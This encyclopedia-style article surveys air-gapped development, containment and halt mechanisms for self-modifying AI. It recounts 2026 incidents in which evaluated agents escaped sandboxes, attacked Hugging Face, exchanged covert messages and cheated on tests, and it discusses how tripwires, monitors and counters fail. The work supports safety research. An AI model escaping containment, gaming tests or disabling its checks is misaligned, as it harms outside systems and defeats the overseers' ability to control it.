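# Air-gapped development and outside review of self-modifying AI code

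## What the practice is and where it came from

Air-gapped development with outside review is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence systems that can change their own code or help build their successors. Developers run such a system on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. They stop the system at set points, copy its code and related files to a separate machine, and examine them there. People from outside the organisation also conduct their own reviews at intervals. The system continues from its new version only if the changes pass. Otherwise, the developers restore an earlier version. The idea combines computer security research from the 1970s with an older worry about machines that improve themselves faster than people can follow.

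### What changes when a system modifies itself

A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes its own program, tools, training process or learned parameters, or those of its successor. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) used "self-modification" more narrowly, for programs that rewrite how their code looks without changing what it does, usually to hide from analysis. He used "self-improvement" for programs that tune their own performance, and he expected the gains to shrink quickly. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster the first time it works on its own source code and another 3% faster the second time, but it would soon stop getting faster.

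Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. Yampolskiy thought that only this loop could replace the original algorithm with a different one several times, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. He also described an indirect form, in which people and AI software build the next version together. Work at leading laboratories, where AI systems now write much of the code, is closer to this indirect form than to a machine rewriting itself alone.

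Where changes occur in the system matters a great deal to anyone who has to read them. Most current AI systems are built around a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are learned numbers, often billions of them. Training code is the program that produces the weights from data. The scaffold is an ordinary program that surrounds the finished model and gives it tools, memory and instructions.

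If a system edits its scaffold to keep notes from one task to the next, an inspector can compare the old and new versions, find the added lines and follow what they do, at least up to the point where they call the model. Changes to the training code are also readable, but their result isn't known until someone runs the code, and one altered line in the rule for scoring answers can shift every weight in the next model. Comparing the weights themselves yields a very long list of numbers that went up or down, with no indication of what the changes are for. The inspector must instead test the model's behaviour or use methods that only partly interpret its internals. A promise to "review the code" therefore provides much less assurance for a system that retrains itself than for one that only edits its scaffold.

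A scaffold edit can also take effect within the same run, while new weights need a training run, which gives developers a natural moment to step in.

Some changes also deserve more suspicion than others of the same size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, argued that in systems that maintain their own software, developers might tolerate occasional errors in an object-recognition module. They would want far stronger assurance about the core decision-making code, including the module that approves self-modifications. Yampolskiy left open whether some parts of a self-improving program, such as its encoded goals or its checking module, have to stay fixed from one generation to the next.

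### The practice as one cycle

Taken together, the published proposals suggest a cycle that developers would run once for each batch of changes.

1. Isolated development. Developers run the system on a cluster whose machines connect to one another and to nothing outside. Within the cluster they can add a sandbox, a restricted software environment that limits what a program can reach without physical separation.
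2. A stopping point. The run halts at a moment that the developers chose beforehand, such as the start of a new training run, or when a tripwire fires. A tripwire is a check that halts the system or alerts people when a set condition is met.
3. Transfer. Staff copy artefacts to a separate machine. An artefact is anything they take from the system for inspection, such as source code, build instructions, weights or logs.
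4. Inspection. Inspectors, who are people or programs inside the developing organisation, compare the artefacts with the last approved version and try to establish what the changes do.
5. Outside review. At longer intervals, external reviewers from other organisations examine the system itself or the developer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
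6. Approval or rollback. The system continues from the new version, or the developers restore the last version that passed.

The practice is a composite of published proposals, not a single adopted standard. The isolated cluster appears in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), where Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expected a general AI to need many machines in a single data centre, linked to each other but not to the internet. They also proposed a tripwire that detects when a system has modified itself. One practical advantage of this check is that people can build it without understanding the system's plans.

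The same authors called for many independent experts to review the container, not the code that the AI had written. The transfer and outside-review steps come more from ordinary software security and auditing than from the literature on containing AI.

Even the early steps depend on assumptions that their proposers had not confirmed. In 2015 Yampolskiy listed it as an open question whether recursive self-improvement can happen at all in an isolated system, without the internet or other people. He also listed whether developers can pause it at any point for as long as they like. He hoped for a system that would improve itself to a certain level and then wait for instructions.

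He also noted that a safety proof applies only to the source code it covers, so each modification needs a new proof. He suspected that re-proving slightly modified code would be easier than starting over. If he was right, frequent stops with small changes are easier to check than rare stops with large ones. If a system replaced most of its code between two stops, its inspectors would have already approved little of the code in front of them.

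### From the intelligence explosion to the confinement problem

The worry behind the practice goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was counting on the machine to supply the method of control, and containment is an attempt to have some method in place before anyone has to rely on the machine's docility.

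The technical side began with a much more ordinary problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might not do what its owner advertised, in which case the customer can use the wrong outputs as evidence for a complaint. It might also leak the data to its owner, generally without any sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance "short of program certification", and he focused on the leak. He defined the confinement problem as how to keep a running program from passing information to any program except its caller.

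Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He thought this sufficient but quite impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. He therefore allowed calls to trusted programs and required any untrusted program the confined program called to be confined too. He also distinguished three kinds of channel through which information might pass: storage that another program can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill the service's owner sends, and covert channels, which were not meant for communication. A trustworthy operating system would have to block every one, and Lampson doubted that they could all be rigorously identified in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel took too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it could carry.

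The air gap and the sandbox address the leaks Lampson's note describes, while inspection addresses a question he set aside, whether a program does what it should. Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it preserves nothing within itself from one call to the next. A self-modifying system cannot meet that condition because its purpose is to carry changes forward. Its developers have to examine what it carries forward, which is harder than wiping it.

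By the early 1990s, the engineer Eric Drexler was arguing that people could hold superhuman machines within rules or physical confinement and safely examine and use their results. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free them. Vinge also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the dangerous version.

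The thought experiment about the house depends on a prisoner who has years to think and keeps talking to the masters. A scheduled halt removes some of that thinking time, so the cycle answers part of the objection. It doesn't answer the other part, because the system also produces the files that inspectors read.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea its best-known name. According to a blog report of a talk he gave, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he considered simulated evolution the most plausible route to intelligence far beyond the human level. He wanted it to happen inside a virtual world that people create and monitor, which he presented as the safest route and a way to control the effects of an intelligence explosion.

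When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he was less hopeful. He wrote that a world from which nothing leaks would be pointless, because people must be able to observe an AI for it to be useful, and observing it already lets information out. People would also have to keep information about themselves from leaking in, since a system that understood human psychology could work out how to get released. An informal role-playing exercise known as the AI-box experiment had already raised that possibility. He concluded that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly impossible, but that people could still use virtual worlds to observe weaker systems for an initial period.

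Chalmers's 2010 argument also contains an early version of the stopping point. He suggested building the first systems to be averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding on the next. This restraint would come from the system's own values, whereas later proposals rely on operators to stop the system. He also proposed giving systems access to their own code only after people had observed them and judged them benign. A self-modifying system has that access from the start, so people have to observe it while it is already making changes.

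Yampolskiy (2011) then took up Chalmers's proposal in *Leakproofing the singularity*, published in the 2012 volume of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and defined the AI confinement problem in Lampson's vocabulary. The task is to keep an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. The usual term today is "containment", which also covers effects on the outside world other than communication. Older texts use "confinement" or "boxing".

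### Time for testing, or permanent control

Most advocates of containment claim only that it gives people time to test a system and correct it before anyone relies on it. Others have hoped for permanent control, in which people keep using a dangerous system because it cannot get out. Drexler's position, as Vinge reported it, comes closest to this second view.

Yampolskiy has done as much as anyone to develop AI confinement, yet he said only that his 2012 protocol, which was meant to be more secure than earlier ones, "might delay" harm. In *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general readers, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers "a little more time" to find a lasting solution. After a long review of the evidence, Yampolskiy (2022) argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any means. Stuart Armstrong had similar doubts about oracles,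 which are confined systems that only answer questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he judged them strictly safer than general AI but still not particularly safe, because the people who consult them remain open to manipulation and dependence.

Babcock and colleagues agreed with the sceptics that containment is "not a long-term solution" and treated it as a tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties. Two of these properties are value learning, where a system learns what people value and acts to further it, and corrigibility, where a system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. A system with both would not need a container, but experience with software suggests that developers will not get either right on the first attempt, so the failed attempts need to be contained. A year earlier, in *The AGI Containment Problem*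 (2016), the same three authors had started from the same point, expecting prudent teams to do significant testing of a general AI before using it.

Containment is much easier to defend as a way to test a system than as a way to control it permanently. For testing, a barrier has to hold against one version of the system for as long as the tests last. For permanent control, it would have to hold against every later version, including versions more capable than the people who designed it. The case against permanent control rests more on argument than measurement, since neither Vinge nor Chalmers had a superhuman system to study. Still, the burden of showing that a barrier can last falls on advocates of permanent control, and Lampson's doubt that anyone could list every channel through which even an ordinary program might leak information counts against them.

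Buying time helps only if the tests give true results. Babcock and colleagues expected an unsafe general AI to have reasons to falsify tests and mislead the people running them, so they did not think an air gap was enough. They pointed out that disconnecting the machines from the internet does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from the AI running on them.

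## Developing on isolated machines

An air-gapped machine has no link to the outside, so a system running on it can't download tools, copy itself to a rented server or look up the answers to its own tests, however many software flaws it finds. A firewall gives weaker protection because it is a program that blocks traffic on a link that still exists, and a flaw in the program or a mistake in its settings can let traffic through.

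On an isolated machine, the system still shares processors, memory and storage with the programs that test it and record what it does, and staff still carry files in and out. *The AGI Containment Problem* warned that developers may accidentally break the isolation by creating a connection while they work around a technical problem. It added that a running computer can give off radio signals that someone outside could pick up. Shielding against these signals existed in 2016, but mainly in military use.

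### Six requirements for a container

In that paper, a container is an addition or change to the software beneath an AI system that stops the system from breaking rules its developers rely on. The aim was to let developers treat the system as a series of calculations, each of which depends only on its stated inputs and changes nothing except its output. Each of the paper's six requirements rules out some departure from this ideal.

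| Requirement | What the container has to do | What an air gap contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Let developers know exactly what the system interacts with, and block everything else | Blocks network routes to the outside, but no routes within the cluster |
| Honest logs | Keep the system from controlling the records and debugging tools that people use to study it | Nothing |
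| Reliable checks | Run tripwires that the system can neither remove nor examine in detail | Nothing |
| Reproducibility | Produce the same result when developers rerun the system on the same inputs | A little, since no live outside data changes between runs |
| Secure reset | Return the hardware to a clean state after each test | Nothing |
| Isolation between tests | Stop experiments on the same hardware, or at the same time, from exchanging information | Nothing within the cluster |

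The paper's main objection to relying on an air gap is that it leaves the tests and the hardware exposed. This is especially serious for a self-modifying system, because tampering with either would undermine the cycle of stopping, inspecting and restoring. If a new version can write to its own test log, inspectors would be comparing versions using a record that the new one could have altered. If a version changes the firmware (the program stored inside a hardware component), restoring the earlier code would not undo that change, so the approved code would run on a machine with unapproved firmware. Reproducibility matters too, because an inspector who reruns a version and gets a different result can't easily tell a fault from chance.

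A system doesn't have to be hostile to people to interfere with its tests. The paper gives the example of an AI trained only to score as highly as possible in a Super Mario game. Human players already use bugs in such games to skip levels and raise their scores. A more capable player might use bugs to get out of the game and into the computer that runs it, where it could get a higher score. The paper also notes that developers learn how dangerous a system is mainly by testing it, so they have to run the tests before they know whether running them is safe.

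### Layers, clusters and graphics processors

Because no single barrier meets all six requirements, Babcock and colleagues proposed defence in depth, in which several mechanisms surround the system and each guards against the failure of the others. They advised developers to combine different kinds of mechanisms, since tools of one kind tend to share limitations. A programming language that restricts what code can do might form an inner layer. An operating-system sandbox could surround it, followed by a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, and finally an air gap. The system can attack an outer layer only after breaking through the ones inside it.

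A 2017 search of a public database of security flaws gave researchers good reason to distrust any single tool. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but they saw no reason to think any of these products would ever withstand an intelligence greater than a human's.

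Layers protect better when each has an alarm. If the system breaks an inner layer and sets off a detector, developers can shut it down before it starts on the next one, and it loses its progress. The proposal was to put the detectors in the outer layers, where the system would find them harder to notice or disable. This works only if a person or program acts on the alarm in time.

The layers can also offer less protection than they appear to. An output that persuades an operator to help can bypass all the remaining software barriers at once. The paper's diagram places the running AI in the innermost position and shows that it could gain the ability to run arbitrary code within its own process through either a memory fault in its program or a mechanism that deliberately allows self-modification. Developers of a self-modifying system supply that mechanism themselves, so they give up the innermost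 layer before the first test begins.

A cluster makes the work even harder, because ordinary sandboxes were not designed for a program spread over many connected machines. Babcock and colleagues pictured each machine running an AI process with very few permissions alongside an enforcer with high permissions that supervises it. The enforcers have to apply the same rules on every machine while the AI processes exchange the large amounts of data they need to work as one system. The researchers expected most existing tools to be unsuitable or to need considerable adaptation.

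Graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in a neural network, add a separate problem. The software that drives them is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware, which is risky in a component the AI uses constantly. The chips also share memory with the host computer without the protections that ordinary processors have. The paper suggests checking and limiting the commands that reach the chips, but leaves open how best to handle the risk. Developers can't leave the chips out, so this is probably the weakest part of the case for building a container from existing tools.

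### Guillotine and the RAND security levels

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor designed around this hardware problem. A hypervisor is the software that runs a virtual machine and controls what it can use. On an ordinary computer, the two share parts of the same processor, and information can leak from one to the other. Guillotine gives the hypervisor and the AI model separate processor cores and memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read or change their memory, and cut their power. The model's cores have no physical path to the hypervisor's memory.

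The model also can't use a graphics processor, disk or network card directly. It writes a request to shared memory, and the supervisor examines it before passing it on. This addresses the problem that Babcock and colleagues left open, but it adds a check to one of the busiest data paths in the system. Mickens and colleagues presented an architecture without a prototype or any measurement of how much the check would slow a model down.

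Their design has four layers. Above the special hardware is a deliberately simple hypervisor, which they wanted developers to prove correct mathematically. Physical fail-safes come next, followed by laws that would require dangerous models to run on Guillotine and inspectors to visit the sites. The physical layer supports six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model can exchange data with the outside through ports that the supervisor monitors.
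2. Probation: the supervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. Severed: the model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can examine them.
4. Offline: all cores lose power, and the system physically disconnects its network and power cables.
5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
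6. Immolation: fire, flooding or another physical means destroys the installation.

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can tighten isolation, but loosening it takes five. A model that won over four administrators still could not loosen its restrictions, and the other three could tighten them. The system also goes offline automatically if the supervising cores and the administrators' console stop receiving regular signals from each other.

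At Guillotine's standard isolation level, the model may communicate over a network, so it is not air-gapped in normal use. Physical disconnection is an emergency measure that also cuts the power. The design relies on a detector to recognise misbehaviour, which Mickens and colleagues left for others to supply. Even excellent isolation controls are of limited use if administrators have no reliable way to know when to use them.

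The design also fits awkwardly with self-modification. Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine for a finished model that answers requests after training. Their hardware stops the model from creating new executable code or altering its existing code, to prevent recursive self-improvement. Guillotine could hold one approved version while it runs, but the paper does not describe how to contain a system while that system is rewriting itself.

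The best-known scale for securing AI systems addresses a different threat, the theft of a model's weights by outsiders. Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published it in 2024, defining five security levels for the places where models run. As Mickens and colleagues summarise the scale, from level two upwards the weights stay on servers, with no copies on personal devices. At levels four and five, models run inside confidential computing environments, where hardware protects data even while the computer is using it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also suggested protecting weights by making AI systems able to operate offline, isolated from networks that their operators do not trust.

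Measures against theft and escape overlap, since a cluster with no outside link is harder both to enter and to leave. But a high security level doesn't by itself show that a system is well contained. The thief in the RAND scenario wants to read the weights, whereas a contained system may already have legitimate access to its own. Confidential computing can even hinder oversight, because it hides a computation from other software on the machine, and overseers of a self-modifying system want to see as much as they can. Mickens and colleagues also noted that the RAND work did not give detailed technical plans for reaching each security level.

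### What containment costs developers

*The AGI Containment Problem* sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as burdensome as developing or using a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or makes it harder to develop. Heavy containment severely limits performance, development or usefulness.

Babcock and colleagues later classed virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes as light containment. Medium measures included specialised hardware, live supervision by a separate system with regular drills, and keeping the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is meant to hold even against a superintelligence, so it has to block any escape that seems possible in theory. For this, they suggested limiting the system to a few yes-or-no answers, running it entirely on encrypted data, or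 putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

They did not place the air gap in any of these three groups. How much it hinders development depends on what the developers need from outside. For a program that plays old video games, an air gap may be a minor inconvenience. For a model built to search the web and use online tools, it removes part of the training material, which would make it at least a medium measure and perhaps a heavy one.

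Competition arguably rules out heavy containment. If several groups are racing to build the same technology, any group that accepts a severe handicap will fall behind those that don't. Groups that expect this will refuse the handicap, so the safeguard will protect nobody. Babcock and colleagues therefore put their hopes in medium measures, which keep costs within the same order of magnitude. They thought that responsible researchers who knew they might be building a human-level system would probably accept these measures.

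This conclusion assumes that developers are racing. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, an older forum post, instead describes a hypothetical single large, publicly funded project like the Manhattan Project. It predicts that such a project would research its safety protocols alongside the main work and produce an early system weak enough to study under strict control. Heavy containment is much easier for a single project than for five competing companies. Several companies are competing in 2026, so the race assumption fits the present better, although a law that bound them all equally would weaken it.

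Usability also affects security. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues worried that a researcher who ran into a container's limits would break something important to get around them. A medium measure that staff follow may therefore protect more than a heavy one they evade. Babcock and colleagues also thought light containment was unlikely to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. That leaves developers of such systems with medium containment, and their security depends heavily on whether it works.

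### The failures of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested restricted environments against very capable models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a series of internal cybersecurity evaluations in which models ran with reduced safeguards on virtual machines in the cloud. The machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, which had an outside connection. The models got past the controls, reached the internet and exchanged messages with one another without permission.

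The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) counted four compromised services in total, including Hugging Face.

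Much as in the Super Mario example, the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer they needed, because they misunderstood how OpenAI's version of the test worked. The extra effort did not raise their scores.

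OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team closed one route and later rebuilt the affected service. Leaders of that response did not know about the messages, and the evaluations resumed. Agents regained internet access by July 8. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI's own alarm did not prompt an investigation until July 19, and the company connected it to the attack a day later.

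OpenAI had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but was not running them on these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

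OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports stronger isolation, with controls that should prevent a single compromised program or service from opening a route to the internet. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, the computing power models use to produce outputs. That is well within the range Babcock and colleagues considered acceptable for medium containment. The effect of the delays is harder to quantify, and OpenAI described them only as a "great cost".

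The second incident came on September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced these changes. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

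This was much less harmful than the July attack but more worrying in one respect. OpenAI had already known for two months that its models looked for ways out, and it had strengthened its barriers and extended its monitoring. The alarm worked, but the step that should have followed it failed. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls and said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system with further attacks of its own. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026).

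Other organisations had similar trouble. 程 reported that Anthropic reviewed its records after the July disclosure and found three incidents in which its model Claude had entered real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A Meta model entered a real website during a test and changed its database. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised online actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models over ten rounds of testing. These cases make it hard to blame the problem on one careless company, but they do not give a failure rate, because the tests differed and some involved telling the models to attack computer systems.

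### What the failures mean for true air gaps

After July, security specialists called for physical separation. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that air-gapping "isn't optional anymore". Sidhu is very likely right about the attacks on outside services. In both OpenAI incidents, the models reached the internet over existing connections. On a cluster with no outside connection, the same flaws would have led only to other machines in the cluster. It is also easier to confirm that a cluster has no outside link than to confirm that a complicated set of permissions has no flaw. OpenAI had tested and validated the July sandbox before the models got out of it.

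An air gap would not have prevented everything that happened in July. The agents could still have exchanged messages through shared internal services and attacked the research cluster if it was on the same side of the gap. OpenAI's investigation also found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. The agent needed nothing from outside its test environment to do this. A self-modifying system that cheated this way could keep a change that had made it better only at cheating, and the inspectors would have good test results as a reason to accept that change.

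OpenAI then moved closer to an air gap without adopting one. On October 23, it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened the containment of its most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported that the models now practise on a copy of the web stored in OpenAI's own collection, which they can still search and browse. Around this setup, the company put several layers of the kind that Babcock and colleagues had recommended, including restricted software environments inside virtual machines, with firewalls outside them.

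A stored copy of the web weakens one of the main practical objections to an air gap. Models that will later work online need practice at searching and using websites, and until recently that seemed to require a live connection. The stored copy makes physical separation look like a moderate burden rather than a heavy one, though it can't reproduce everything, such as pages that change or services that respond in new ways.

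OpenAI's facility still has outside connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement. When OpenAI set its own models to attack the new environment, they found ways out of virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems and added monitoring.

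The messages between tasks matter most for judging air gaps. The tasks ran on the same physical machine and did not need a network to communicate, so an air gap would have left that channel open. *The AGI Containment Problem* implied this in 2016 by listing isolation between tests as a separate requirement. In most of the messaging trials, however, OpenAI had given the agents hints about where to look or how to encode a message, so the trials show that such a channel can work but provide little evidence of how often an agent would find one unprompted.

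None of these cases involved a true air gap, so they can't show how well one would contain a capable system or how long its operators would maintain it. The connections that remain in OpenAI's new environment suggest where the pressure to weaken an air gap would come from. People who run a large cluster want to measure it, log its activity and control who can use it, and outside services make this easier. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described the company's safeguard during research as containing models in sandboxed environments.

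## Pausing self-modification for human approval

An isolated cluster limits what a self-modifying system can reach, but not how much it can change itself while nobody is watching. Developers also need a rule for when the system stops and a way to decide which changes it keeps. An early proposal from 2001 let the programmers decide which changes to keep, but most of the self-modifying systems that researchers have built since 2023 use an automatic test.

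### The improvements counter

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a researcher at the organisation later renamed MIRI, considered what to do if a system suddenly began improving itself faster than its programmers could follow. He argued that when this becomes possible depends on the system's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, which are unrelated to how much work the programmers have done to make it safe. He therefore wanted a temporary delay, a "controlled ascent", to let them catch up.

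His trigger for the delay was an "improvements counter", which goes up by one each time the system makes an improvement, such as a new rule of thumb, a better version of an old one, a successful adjustment to a setting, or a discovery. In his example, a fairly primitive system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day.

The first version of the counter detects sudden rises in the rate of improvement. If the system makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, fifty times the normal number, the counter alerts the programmers, saves the system's state and shuts it down. The check runs after every improvement because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour and the check takes almost no computation.

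Yudkowsky then described a more general version, which counts the improvements that programmers have not yet validated, however long they take to build up. The programmers validate with a switch or a typed command, which might clear everything up to half an hour earlier. He set three thresholds, which the system would reach at very different times depending on its speed.

| Unvalidated improvements | Response | Time at 1,000 a day | Time at 10,000 an hour |
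|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert | 10 days | 1 hour |
| 50,000 | The system stops improving itself but keeps running | 50 days | 5 hours |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down | 51 days | 5 hours 6 minutes |

The last row assumes improvements continue at the same rate after the halt. Yudkowsky allowed for another 1,000 because some learning might go on automatically. He thought an immediate shutdown at 50,000 would be too extreme.

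At the normal rate, programmers who validated at the end of each working day would never trigger a halt. Even if they all took two weeks off, the 14,000 unvalidated improvements would set off the alert but not the halt. If the system sped up to 10,000 improvements an hour, programmers who were watching could keep it running by validating repeatedly, but if it sped up overnight with nobody there, it would halt within about five hours. The general version also catches a slower rise that the first version misses. At 2,000 improvements an hour, the system makes 48,000 a day and never reaches the daily limit, but its unvalidated total reaches 50,000 after 25 hours.

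Yudkowsky expected almost every alarm to be false, meaning that no runaway improvement had begun. He still thought a steep rise should happen with programmers present, not at three in the morning. Halting the system would also help programmers make several coordinated changes without it changing at the same time.

Validation in this scheme records only that the programmers were watching and that the system still looked all right. Reading a normal day's 1,000 improvements at one minute each would take almost 17 hours. If the system made 10,000 improvements an hour, a programmer would have about a third of a second for each. The counter can therefore show that someone recently paid attention to the system, but not that anyone understood the changes.

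### Where the counter fails

Yudkowsky called the counter "a makeshift safeguard" and acknowledged that it measures the quantity of improvements, not their quality. It would therefore miss a system that took off through a few very important changes, or one that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements.

The system might also remove the counter, even without a hostile motive. While tidying up its own code, it could treat an undocumented feature that sometimes stops it from working as a bug. Yudkowsky wanted the counter to trigger before the system could rewrite all its code, and he thought a limit of fifty normal days' work would probably be low enough.

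A more capable system may understand itself well enough to notice that it was switched off for eight hours, and may treat the interruption as a fault to correct. Yudkowsky thought that beyond this level, a halt works only if the system cooperates, so its own goals must lead it to stop. He proposed giving it the belief that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it harmful. In his example, the value the system places on further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at 50,000 unvalidated improvements, and to −10,000 at 51,000. For systems of intermediate ability, he added a hard-coded shutdown at 51,050 in case these goals failed.

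Developers want a reliable halt because they are unsure of the system's goals, but this solution works through those goals and is only as reliable as they are. The hard-coded shutdown helps only while the system hasn't found it or doesn't object to it. Yudkowsky also doubted that even a cooperative system would accept a permanent delay, or repeated temporary delays that it attributed to the developers' loss of nerve.

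Yampolskiy left open the question of whether people can pause self-modification at will. They can in the systems researchers have built since 2015, because an ordinary program outside the part that changes starts each round, and operators can pause the process by not starting the next one. A system that controlled its own schedule would be much harder to pause, and the question remains open for such systems.

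Yampolskiy also argued that improvements are hard to count because a change usually makes a system better in one area and worse in another. If a system becomes better at chess and worse at poker, its developers must have decided beforehand whether that counts as an improvement.

### Systems built to rewrite themselves

Researchers have tried self-modification on a small scale. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 improve the program that was calling it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, produce many generations of itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) presents AIDE², in which an agent that does AI research rewrites its own program. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, built a research agent whose changes to itself must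 pass a check.

In all four, the system could change its scaffold but not the weights of the underlying model, so a person could read the changes.

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | Who approved changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The "improver", a program that uses a model to improve other programs | The model, the tasks and the scoring | An automatic score | Between 1.5 and 54 percentage points over the first improver on five new tasks |
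| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including its tools and working methods | The model, the archive of versions and the method of choosing which version to modify | Automatic tests | From 20% to 50% on one coding benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another |
| AIDE² | The research agent's program | The model and the evaluation budget | An automatic grade on hidden data | Seven accepted improvements in eight days |
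| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, stored advice and the procedure for proposing changes | The model, graders, hidden data, budget and gate | An automatic gate, with human review of unusually large gains | None, because the gate rejected the only change it tested |

None of the four depended on an air gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran in sandboxes with limited network access and used models that companies provide online, which an air gap would have blocked.

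#### STOP

STOP's first improver was a short, human-written program that asked the model for several better versions of a given program, scored each one and returned the best. Zelikman and colleagues then applied the improver to its own code, so that each version used the model to look for an improver that scored higher. Each new version is *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*), where *I* is an improver, *L* is the model and *û* is the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of practice tasks.

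With GPT-4, average performance rose over the first few rounds. The largest gain on a new task was from 21.2% to 75.1%, on a standard logic puzzle. With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance fell on average, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%. STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite becomes the program that writes the next version.

Selection by score also rewarded behaviour the researchers did not want. When they did not strictly enforce limits on computing use, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements from each model, under 1% would have bypassed the sandbox, and a written warning did not lower the rate.

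This rate is low, but a self-modifying system makes many proposals. At GPT-4's rate of 0.42%, a run of 1,000 would contain about four such attempts.

#### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving the change will help. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests. In each round, the outer program chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it shows it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.

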